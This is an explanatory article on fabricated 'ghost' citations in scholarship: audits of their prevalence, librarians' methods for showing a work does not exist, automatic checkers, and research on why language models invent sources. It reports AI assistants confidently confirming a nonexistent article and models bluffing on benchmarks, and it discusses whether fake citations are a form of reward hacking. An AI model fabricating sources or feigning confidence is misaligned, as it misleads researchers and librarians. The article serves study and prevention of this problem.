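Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, was reading a manuscript submitted to a journal he helps edit when he saw that it cited him for an article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication." In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), he recounts looking for the title online. He first found it listed in a different journal with different authors, himself and Nelli Piattoeva. The two have written together, but they didn't write this article.

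Tay had looked into the same citation in 2025, when Google Scholar listed 43 citations of it. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If those dates are right, a person probably produced the first version by garbling a real reference, since Williamson and Piattoeva published on related topics in 2019 and 2020. Tay isn't sure the dates are right, because the papers come from very poor sources.

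Once Google Scholar had created an entry for the title, anyone who searched for it there would find it. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-5.2 Instant, to locate the article. It replied that the article existed and pointed to a web page from another journal that only cited the article. A researcher who trusted this answer would add one more citation, which Google Scholar could count and another assistant could find. The paid version sometimes found a post exposing the citation as fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the request. Tay tested only one reference, on models that are now a year old, so we know the loop can happen but not how often it happens with current assistants.

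This citation probably spread in other ways besides copying. Someone who copies a reference normally copies its journal and authors too, but these vary between versions of this one. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes a later study of the citation, which describes such references as predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. We would expect this if models had produced some versions from scratch.

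Ghost citations may also feed back into models through training, though more slowly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that future models will learn today's ghost citations from the papers in their training text. Tay doubts this matters much, because any one ghost citation is such a tiny share of that text, though he hadn't seen anyone test it.

### What the audits measured

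Zhao and colleagues also ran the largest audit of published references, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Their software looked for each title in large research indexes, used a language model to remove references to things like websites, and searched Google Scholar for whatever remained.

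Some real works are impossible to match, so the researchers didn't count every failure as a ghost citation. They measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen since ChatGPT appeared. Put simply, if $N_t$ is the number of references in month $t$, $u_t$ is the share that the software couldn't match, and $u_0$ is the usual share before ChatGPT, then

$$\text{ghost citations in month } t \approx N_t\,(u_t - u_0).$$

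In August 2025 this excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The estimated total for 2025 is at least 146,932 ghost citations. This includes a projection for the rest of the year, because the data end in August. It also relies on sampling, since nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked only one paper in ten.

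They consider the figure a lower bound, partly because their software accepts a reference if the title is real, even when other details are wrong. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it. "Education governance and datafication" would probably pass as a real article this way, so the audit tends to miss the ghost citations that have spread most widely. On the other hand, they assume that ordinary matching failures stayed at their old level.

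Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, checked PubMed Central differently, including only references that had an identification number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Their software compared each reference with the record under that number, used an AI model to help filter out formatting problems, and searched four databases for the rest. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and confirmed about 91 percent of the references the software had called fabricated. This check couldn't show how many fabricated references the software had missed.

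Xu and colleagues studied eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 research assistants spent about a month checking by hand. Only 739 were invalid: 603 were untraceable, and the rest were real works with seriously wrong details. The team also checked 400 references that the software had accepted and found nothing wrong. That result doesn't rule out an error rate as high as 0.75 percent, which would mean over 16,000 missed cases in 2.2 million references.

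*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) audited four conferences, three of which Xu and colleagues had also covered. It counted a reference if the work didn't exist or its author list was substantially wrong, and ignored smaller errors such as a wrong year. *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Veerbeek, 2026) examined open-access work from Dutch universities and counted a reference only after a manual check.

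| Audit | Corpus and period | What counts | Method | Result | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references; three preprint servers and PubMed Central; 2020 to August 2025 | Rise in untraceable titles since ChatGPT | Automatic title search | At least 146,932 in 2025 | No error rate for single references; subtracts the earlier level |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references; PubMed Central; January 2023 to February 2026 | Has a PubMed number, but the title is in no database | Automatic comparison, AI filter, database search | One paper in 2,828 (2023), 458 (2025) and 277 (early 2026) | About 9% of flagged references wrong; misses not measured |
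| Xu and colleagues | 2.2 million references; eight AI and security conferences; 2020 to 2025 | Untraceable work, or real work with seriously wrong details | Automatic title search, then people checked every flag | 1.07% of papers; 1.61% in 2025 | 71% of flags were false alarms; no misses in a sample of 400 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers at four AI and security conferences, before and after ChatGPT | Nonexistent work, or substantially wrong authors | Automatic database search, then web search | At two conferences in 2025, about one paper in 20 had at least two | Counts "likely" cases |
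| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from five large publishers; 2025 | Work that doesn't seem to exist | AI tool, then people checked the 100 most suspicious | 65 publications, or about 1.6% | 22 of the 100 were false alarms and 13 unclear; hundreds of lower-risk cases unchecked |
| Veerbeek | 136,471 articles with Dutch authors; January 2023 to February 2026 | Neither the title nor the journal details lead to a work | Database search, AI-assisted web search, then people | One journal article in 550; recently one in 200 | Over 90% of hand-checked references weren't ghosts; skipped articles with only one suspect |

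### Why the rates don't match

Even audits of the same papers can disagree widely. Topaz and Zhao both covered PubMed Central. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 ghost citations per 10,000 papers. They had checked about 39 references in each paper, so the share of references was

$$\frac{51.3}{10{,}000 \times 39} \approx 0.013 \text{ percent}.$$

Zhao's figure for August was 0.27 percent, about 20 times as high. Much of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that publishers or PubMed Central, not authors, usually add the PubMed numbers. If so, ghost citations will seldom have a number, because there is no record to link them to, and most of them may be among the 23 percent of references without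 one. Zhao's figure may also be too high if real works have become harder to match.

The measured rate also depends on what counts as a nonexistent source. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the right conference but four wrong authors and a page number on which no paper begins. Software that checks only titles would accept it, but Russinovich and colleagues would count it as a ghost citation, which may help explain why their rates for leading conferences are so high. They found at least two likely ghost citations in about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. According to The Decoder, the detection company GPTZero confirmed ghost citations in 51 of 4,841 papers from the same conference, or about one in 95.

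Software that checks references can also make real ones look nonexistent. H. Kemal İlter first reported that 17 percent of the references in 50 survey papers about AI couldn't be traced. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), he went back to the papers' original bibliographies and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent. None of the references he had originally flagged was fabricated. His first program had extracted the references from PDF files, a process that often scrambles the text.

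The audits agree much better about the trend. Zhao and Topaz both date the sharpest rise to the middle of 2024, and Veerbeek finds a steep increase from 2025. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found ghost citations in nearly 300 papers from three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of those papers from the most recent conference. Xu's rate of invalid references stayed between 0.76 and 0.98 percent from 2020 to 2024, then jumped to 1.61 percent. Since the rate was already close to 1 percent before ChatGPT, many of these references must either have come from people or have been real works that were very hard to find.

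AI is the most likely cause of the rise. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested that AI had helped write them, and in fields where such wording was common. Topaz and colleagues say that changes in indexing and *paper mills*, which sell fraudulent research papers, may also have contributed.

It is less clear why the rise took so long. Topaz and colleagues point to the months between submitting a paper and publishing it, but the rise came at the same time on preprint servers, which have no such delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause was newer AI tools that search and add citations automatically. Xu and colleagues suspect AI agents that write whole sections, but neither group tested its explanation.

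### How often models invent references

The audits measure what reaches print, which depends on authors and editors as well as on AI. Xu and colleagues measured the models alone by asking 13 of them for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. About half of the 331,809 usable references were invalid. The rate ranged from 14 percent for a DeepSeek model to 95 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22 percent, GPT-5 at 51 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59 percent. A check of 400 references that the software had marked invalid confirmed that 392 were.

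Models did best with famous works, which appeared repeatedly across runs, and worst with recent ones. The share of invalid references was 28 percent for those dated 2000 and 99 percent for those dated 2025. This is unsurprising, since the models' training text contained few papers from 2025, if any. The share also varied widely by subject, averaging 29 percent for references on computation and language and 80 percent for those on digital libraries.

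These rates don't measure how often a person using an assistant today will get a ghost citation. The newest of the 13 models dates from September 2025. The researchers also asked for a fixed number of references, so a model that could recall only eight good ones still had to supply ten. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but Xu and colleagues turned it on through another company's service, which they warn may not have activated the models' full search tools.

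They also gave each model 100 references to judge, half valid and half invalid, with search turned on. The models were right 38 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is strange, because reversing every verdict would have raised the average to 62 percent. The result may reflect the test more than the models, but it gives no reason to trust their verdicts.

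Half of the references in the model test were invalid, while Xu and colleagues found about one untraceable reference per 3,600 in published conference papers. Most references in a paper don't come from a model, and authors discard some of the bad ones, but nobody has measured how much each of these contributes to the gap.

The researchers' survey of 94 colleagues suggests that people check references inconsistently. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 17 percent said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 41 percent said they encountered invented references often or very often. Among 30 reviewers, 77 percent said they didn't check references thoroughly. People may have been reluctant to admit to bad habits.

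### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

Ghost citations are spread thinly over many papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10 percent of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Of the papers in which Topaz and colleagues found ghost citations, 91 percent had only one or two. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an exception, an article on a urological operation. Of the 30 references that Topaz and colleagues checked in that article, 60 percent were made up.

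The problem is worst in the social sciences and computer science, and among small teams and less experienced researchers. On arXiv, papers with ghost citations had last authors who had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The difference was 73 percent on SSRN but only 27 percent in PubMed Central. Review articles, which doctors and other researchers use to catch up on a subject, had a ghost citation rate 57 percent higher than other biomedical papers. Rates were markedly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least influential tenth, with no clear pattern in between.

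Ghost citations that name a real researcher tend to name someone already prominent. These researchers had 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations than the authors in comparable real references, and were slightly more likely to have male names. Zhao and colleagues found signs of the same skew toward prominent authors among the real references in papers that contained ghost citations. If AI suggested those references too, an author who removes every invented one may still be giving prominent researchers extra credit.

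### How many were caught or corrected

Some editors now catch many ghost citations before publication. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. For the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another AI conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and sent 9,000 to people to check. About 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged reference, and the organizers rejected those with confirmed ghost citations but wouldn't say how many. Shockman says his company's software flags roughly ten times as many suspicious references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers remove most of them. But he sells the software, and the submissions came from trials that may not be typical.

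Zhao and colleagues are more pessimistic. They estimate that 79 percent of the ghost citations in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who aren't asked to check references. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, where 85 percent of the ghost citations survived. But this comparison leaves out manuscripts that journals turned down, so an editor like Johnston, who rejects the whole paper, would have no effect on the 85 percent. The figure shows that journals seldom repair the reference lists of papers they accept, but they may still reject many of the worst manuscripts.

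Corrections after publication are rare. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 percent of the affected papers, perhaps often because nobody had told them. Cabanac reported the dental paper in January, and the journal corrected the reference in March.

Editors and researchers also disagree about how journals should respond to ghost citations. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a ghost citation, since its authors took responsibility for all of it. Maxim Topaz would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on the nonexistent works, and considers a correction more proportionate for one or two incidental references.

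Checking references before publication would avoid much of this argument, and it needn't cost much. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference for about four cents a paper. Checking the references that the software flags takes more work, because most of them are real. In the Dutch audit, the real ones included books from before the internet, translations and chapters behind paywalls.

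## How can anyone tell that a requested item does not exist?

Some real works are as hard to find as works that don't exist, so a librarian who can't find a requested item can't easily tell whether it exists. The same difficulty arose in audits of published references, but the librarian also has a patron waiting and often only one reference to work from.

### What librarians have run into

Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, can usually find recent articles for the hospital's staff easily. She grew suspicious when a psychologist there couldn't find two articles cited by a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*. She told Retraction Watch that she checked the journal issues where the articles should have been and found completely different articles there. She then searched for the rest of the paper's references and found that 12 of the 14 didn't exist.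 The paper's author said that she had used AI tools while drafting and had submitted the wrong draft by mistake.

Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT generated 15 percent of its emailed reference questions. Only some of those ChatGPT questions contain false citations, including some to historical documents that the library supposedly holds. Sarah Falls, who is in charge of the library's work with researchers, says it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist."

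The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives many historians use, has had the same problem. Its *Important notice* warns that chatbots may invent catalog numbers, document descriptions, and platforms. Vergano gives two examples of invented sources, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* quotes a 404 Media report that people asked Eddie Kristan's library for authors named on the 2025 newspaper reading list after it came out. Slashdot's *Librarians Are Being Asked To Find AI-Hallucinated Books* (2025) mentions a survey indicating that patrons may become defensive when a librarian tells them that a title from a chatbot is fictional. A librarian needs better evidence than one empty search to tell such a patron that a book does not exist.

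Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, writes that she expected these requests to decrease as more people learned about invented citations, but they keep coming. The University of Essex library now asks patrons to check that items on an AI-generated list exist before requesting them from other libraries, because its staff have to search for each one. There are few counts of such requests. Jinio and Lastimosa, in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, studied how library workers respond to them, but had only 19 Reddit comments to analyze.

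### The checks, in order

The methods of these librarians and of the researchers who audit references can be combined into seven steps. The search ends if any of the last six turns up the item. What the librarian learns from a failed step depends on the step.

1. Ask where the reference came from. The answer affects how likely the item is to be real. Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University told WKAR that before ChatGPT, she could be fairly certain that a citation somebody sent her existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get. But the origin doesn't settle the matter, since chatbots also cite real works and Waite's false references came from a journal. LLRX's *How to Spot AI Hallucinations Like a Reference Librarian* suggests that false citations look "too right" because they fit the point so perfectly. This is a reason to check, but a well-chosen real source fits the point too.

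2. Correct likely errors. Ojala recalls the case of O. Uplavici, supposedly the author of a paper on dysentery. The name was really the paper's Czech title, which means "about dysentery." Jaroslav Hlava had published the paper in 1887, and nobody corrected the mistake until 1938. A more recent example comes from Xu and colleagues, who couldn't find "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" in Google Scholar or DBLP, an index of computer science. They eventually found a paper by the same authors at the same conference, with a much longer title that spelled out the abbreviations. This step can't rule out an error that the librarian hasn't thought of.

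3. Search for the title and the author separately. A search for both together fails if either is wrong. Of the 30 invented references in *Testing Our Foundations*, 17 had a real title with at least some false authors. One of them credited a real paper on AI code generation to three prominent scholars who hadn't written it. A title search would find that paper, which may be just what the patron needs. Ojala passes on a tip to search for the exact title in Google Scholar, but warns that this isn't foolproof, because the false citation may have come from Google Scholar in the first place. A match should therefore lead to the work itself, or at least to a publisher's or library's record of it.

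4. Test the identifier. A DOI should open a page for the cited work. If it opens nothing or a different work, the reference contains an error, but the work may still be real. İlter found 41 real works with faulty identifiers, 30 of which led to some other work. A correct identifier doesn't prove that the reference is sound, either. One invented reference had the right arXiv number for a real paper called "Self-Refine," but the authors were false and somebody or something had added "with GPT-4" to the title. The librarian has to compare the details as well as click the link.

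5. Open the journal issue and see what is on the cited pages. Waite did this, and so did the librarian who wrote Information Matters' *AI Hallucinations in Academic Research*. It is a stronger check than searching an index, because an issue has a fixed list of contents and the librarian can read all of it. Xu and colleagues went through the complete proceedings of a 2021 conference to confirm that a paper called "Heimdallr" wasn't there. If the cited pages contain another article, the citation is wrong. The work could still have appeared in a different year or journal.

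6. Search WorldCat, as Kristan does, or another catalog shared by many libraries (a union catalog). This step works best for books that many libraries would buy. If WorldCat has no record of a recent novel by Isabel Allende, the novel almost certainly doesn't exist. A family history that somebody printed for relatives might be real and in no library at all. Union catalogs are also much less help with a single article or an unpublished letter.

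7. Ask the author or the archive. Ben Williamson could say at once that he had never written "Education governance and datafication." The person who cited a work is a less reliable witness. When Retraction Watch contacted the author of the paper Waite had checked, she sent a new list of 21 references, of which the reporters could verify only four. All 25 references on her next list appeared to be real. For an archival document, the archive's staff can check whether the reference fits the way they number and arrange their files. But the ICRC points out that a document may be in another institution or that the citation may be incomplete. A real file can also be unavailable, since ICRC archivists sometimes remove references from public access.

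A librarian needn't always follow this order. If the reference gives a journal, volume and page numbers, opening the issue may take two minutes and tell the librarian more than several searches would. Libraries also can't investigate every reference thoroughly. Falls told Vergano that the Library of Virginia would probably have to limit how long its staff spend verifying information, and that it would ask researchers to disclose when a source came from AI.

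Researchers also need a rule for cases where they find a similar paper but not an exact match. Sakai and colleagues first checked any link, identifier, page numbers or venue in the reference, then searched for the title if those didn't lead to the paper. They called a citation nonexistent if they found no corresponding paper, or if the closest one differed in at least two important details, such as the title and the authors. This rule gives the citing author the benefit of the doubt when only one important detail is wrong.

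### How much a failed search proves

Suppose that patrons bring a library 1,000 references to journal articles from chatbots, and that 300 of them are false. The librarian searches for each one once. The search fails for 297 of the 300 false references, or 99 percent. The other three seem to turn up, perhaps because Google Scholar has created an entry for them. The search also misses 14 of the 700 real articles, or 2 percent. The librarian has now failed to find 311 references, of which 297 are false:

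$$\frac{297}{297 + 14} \approx 95 \text{ percent}.$$

One failed search has raised the chance that a reference is false from 30 percent to about 95 percent.

Now suppose that the references are to documents in archives, and that a search misses half of the real ones. The same calculation gives

$$\frac{297}{297 + 350} \approx 46 \text{ percent}.$$

After the failed search, the document is still slightly more likely to be real than not. This is the difficulty that Falls described.

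In general, if $p$ is the chance that a reference was false before the search, $m_f$ is the chance that the search misses a false item, and $m_r$ is the chance that it misses a real one, then

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p\,m_f}{p\,m_f + (1-p)\,m_r}.$$

Since nearly every search misses nearly every false item, the result depends mostly on $p$ and $m_r$.

The numbers in these examples are illustrative, but 2 percent is a reasonable guess for how often a good search misses a real article. In their audit, Zhao and colleagues at first couldn't match 4.9 percent of references. That fell to 1.54 percent after they filtered out nonacademic sources and corrected misread titles. Some of the unmatched references were false, so the share of real works they missed was a little lower. A librarian whose search misses 4.9 percent of real articles could be about 90 percent sure, instead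 of 95, that an article doesn't exist after one failed search.

The starting chance $p$ makes a bigger difference. If only one reference in 1,000 were false, as might have been true of the citations Marcyk received before ChatGPT, the same failed search for an article would leave only about a 5 percent chance that the reference was false. It made sense then to assume the article existed and keep looking. A librarian who does the same today with a list from a chatbot may waste a lot of time. But one who assumes every missing article is an AI invention will wrongly dismiss real ones that patrons found in older books.

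More searches help if they could find what the first one missed. Two independent searches of the archive would both miss a real document only a quarter of the time, and if both failed, the chance that the document was false would rise from 46 to about 63 percent. But if nobody ever cataloged the document, searching the catalog again won't find it. Article databases also share records. OpenAlex takes much of its data from Crossref, the main register of DOIs for scholarly works, so failed searches in both databases are weaker evidence than two independent failures. The librarian learns more by opening the journal issue or writing to the archive, because either can turn up items that the databases lack.

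### Automatic checkers

Software can follow several of the same steps. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free program that removes stray formatting from a reference and looks for it in Crossref. If the match is poor or some details disagree, the program also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the authors each database lists. Abbonato used three databases because none is complete. Crossref, for instance, may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications.

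Such programs have to decide how closely two titles must agree. A common method is to count the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changes}}{\text{length of the longer title}}.$$

Matching titles by similarity allows for small typing errors, but it can also confuse different works. For example, "house plans" and "house plants" differ by one letter. The longer title has 11 letters, not counting the space, so the similarity is $1 - 1/11 \approx 0.91$. Xu and colleagues' program accepted anything above 0.9. A stricter limit would separate these two titles but would reject more real works with a misspelled word or a missing subtitle.

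Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on 104 references that they had verified by hand. 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from a wrong DOI to a work that nobody could trace. The checkers wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references. RefChecker missed only one of the problem references but wrongly flagged 36 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, at 20, but missed 15 problem references. The references came from only three documents, so the ranking might change with others, but none of the five was close to reliable enough to use without a person checking its results.

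A larger test gave similar results for existing tools. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 2,889 correct references and 467 false ones from real manuscripts and scholarly records. GPTZero wrongly flagged 1,358 of the correct references, or 47 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model about a year old, wrongly flagged 1,379. In another test, Shi and colleagues took correct references from official bibliographic records and altered some of them to make false ones. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in that test. Real reference lists are messier, which may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues also found that AI models didn't reliably run a verifiable search, even when told to.

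Their own system did much better, wrongly flagging 149 correct references and missing only 23 false ones. It first compares a reference with those it has already verified. If there is no close match, it searches the web and reads the top results, and a language model checks whether the details agree. The system looks for an authoritative record in places like Google Scholar and publishers' sites only if the details don't agree. This design is sensible because it keeps the slowest search for the difficult cases. But the system uses the same definition of a false reference that Shi and colleagues used to label the test, which may give it an advantage over the other tools.

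Even this system would produce mostly false alarms on ordinary reference lists, because so few references are fabricated. In testing, it caught 95 percent of false references and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of correct ones. In the survey papers that İlter studied, about 14 references in 10,000 were fabricated. At those rates, it would catch about 13 of the 14 but also flag about 515 real references, so only one flag in 40 would be right. References in published papers may be easier to check than those in the test, in which case a larger share of the flags would be right.

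Real works end up on these lists for several reasons. Some are obscure. İlter reviewed 326 doubtful references by hand, and 19 were real works that the program's indexes didn't include. Others are listed because the reference contains an error or the software misread it. İlter's first program sometimes ran a DOI together with the web address that followed it, then reported the DOI as invented. The database can also be wrong. In *Testing Our Foundations*, 828 references seemed to have the wrong authors, but in 229 cases the printed reference was correct and the publisher's data was wrong. One record had "Ches nevar" instead of "Chesñevar."

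The checkers also miss false references that closely resemble real ones. İlter's improved program classed eight of the 13 fabricated references as partial matches because their titles were similar to those of real works. A librarian who looked only at the references marked "not found" would have missed all eight.

Chris Graf, who oversees research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch that authors write references in many ways and often leave out DOIs, and that simple tools can produce false alarms. Automatic checkers are therefore useful for choosing which references a person should look at first, but a flag doesn't prove that a source does not exist.

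### From "not found" to "does not exist"

When searches turn up nothing, a librarian can say "I didn't find it in these places" and name them. This is true whether or not the item exists, and it lets the patron or another librarian look elsewhere. The librarian can say this only about searches that actually ran. İlter's program recorded "not checked" instead of "not found" when a database failed to respond, because a search that didn't run provides no evidence about whether the item exists.

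The librarian can make the stronger statement that the cited pages hold something else only after opening the issue. This shows that the citation is wrong, regardless of how many such references are false, and the patron can confirm it by checking the same pages. It doesn't show that nobody wrote the article, but it may be all the patron needs to know before moving on if they need a source on the subject more than that particular article.

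A librarian has to rule out the other explanations before saying that an item does not exist. For a journal article, that could mean finding something else on the cited pages, finding no trace of the title under any author, and hearing from the supposed author that they never wrote it. A librarian can hardly ever establish that a single archival letter does not exist, because it may be in an uncataloged box or in another country. The ICRC can be much more certain that a platform attributed to it is invented, because it knows which platforms it has run.

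## Why do assistants invent a source instead of saying they cannot find one?

An AI assistant that cannot find a source could say so, as a librarian can, but it often names one anyway. In May 2025 Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and three colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different wrong title without searching the web.

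An invented reference is one kind of *hallucination*, a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model's early training on text makes some hallucinations unavoidable, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing over saying "I don't know."

### How the errors begin

Early training teaches a model to produce text like the text it has read. Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to errors even if everything the model read was true. They compare writing statements with the easier job of sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods. Any language model can sort the pile, because it gives every statement a probability, and the likelier ones can go on the "true" side. Roughly, and under conditions that usually hold after early training,

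$$\text{error rate in writing} \ge 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}.$$

If the training text never mentions somebody's birthday, the model can't tell the real date from the other 364. It judges whether a date is correct no better than a coin toss, so those judgments are wrong half the time, and the formula implies that nearly all such birthdays it writes will be wrong. Facts that appear only once also lead to errors. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong at this stage.

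References don't fit this account very well. Scholars repeat a publication's details on their web pages, in their CVs and in one another's reference lists, so relatively few publications should appear only once. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) suggests that the model may have seen a reference often enough but stored it badly; neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

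### Why guessing pays

Developers train models further after this stage, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues think many remain because of how developers measure progress. On most exams, a blank answer and a wrong answer both score zero, so a student who isn't sure should guess. Most *benchmarks*, the standard tests for comparing models, work the same way. If a model can produce a title that is 10 percent likely to be right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

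Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave at most partial credit. This scoring also gives no credit for a clarifying question. Developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they may choose models that bluff. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined many more questions and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

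Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold $t$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a right answer} \\ 0 & \text{for "I don't know"} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{for a wrong answer.} \end{cases}$$

A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

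which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80 percent sure should answer, because it can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points. At 60 percent it can expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so it should say that it doesn't know.

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. The new part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty and to do this in the benchmarks developers already compete on. A separate hallucination test would do less, because a model that declines to answer when unsure would still score lower on all the other benchmarks.

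### Trying the rule on four models

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges that its answers disagree. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores for questions that didn't mention a penalty.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
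|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

For every 100 questions, Gemini gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones with the safeguard. The safeguard is worth using if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. But it lowers the score by ten points on a benchmark that counts only right answers, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to leave it out.

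When the questions did state the penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. The models also declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty doesn't help much if a model misjudges how likely it is to be right.

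This experiment shows that different scoring would make a safeguard look better to developers, but not that benchmark scoring caused the models to bluff.

### Is the scoring really to blame?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that invention is built into the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer always has to produce the next piece of text, and it learns which words go together, not which things exist. In their view, it therefore can't detect that it has run out of facts, and different rewards would change only how its answers sound. Their remedy is a separate program, the Licensing Oracle, that checks each claim against a structured collection of facts and makes the model decline if the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

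OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* answers this kind of objection by arguing that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A model can learn to produce "I don't know" just as it learns to produce any other text. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that it can, but say the model would be repeating a learned phrase without any sense of when it applies.

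In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a simple classifier to read the internal activity of a small model, Tülu 3, as the model processed citations it had written. Given one invented and one real citation from questions it hadn't been trained on, the classifier picked out the invented one about 89 percent of the time. The model therefore contains information that could help it decline at the right moments, though Naboulsi warns that this doesn't mean the model knows which citations are false.

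The Licensing Oracle is also limited by its collection. As any librarian knows, no catalog lists everything, so a checker that blocked every unlisted work would block real ones too. Looking up a reference before giving it to the user is still a good idea, whoever is right about transformers.

A more modest objection is that nobody has shown that rewards cause models to invent sources. The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) treats the idea that rewards favor answering as a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to train copies of a model with different, randomly assigned rewards and compare how often each copy invents sources.

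Naboulsi compared models at successive stages of training but didn't change the rewards. On questions about obscure real works, the estimated share of replies with at least one invented citation rose from 5 percent after early training to 57 percent at the end. Most of the rise came when the models were learning to imitate example answers, before any stage that rewarded some replies over others. Benchmarks could still have played a part if developers chose the examples because they raised scores. The models also seldom cited anything at first, so they had fewer chances to invent citations.

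Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, where assistants should be most likely to bluff, but it wasn't. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven."

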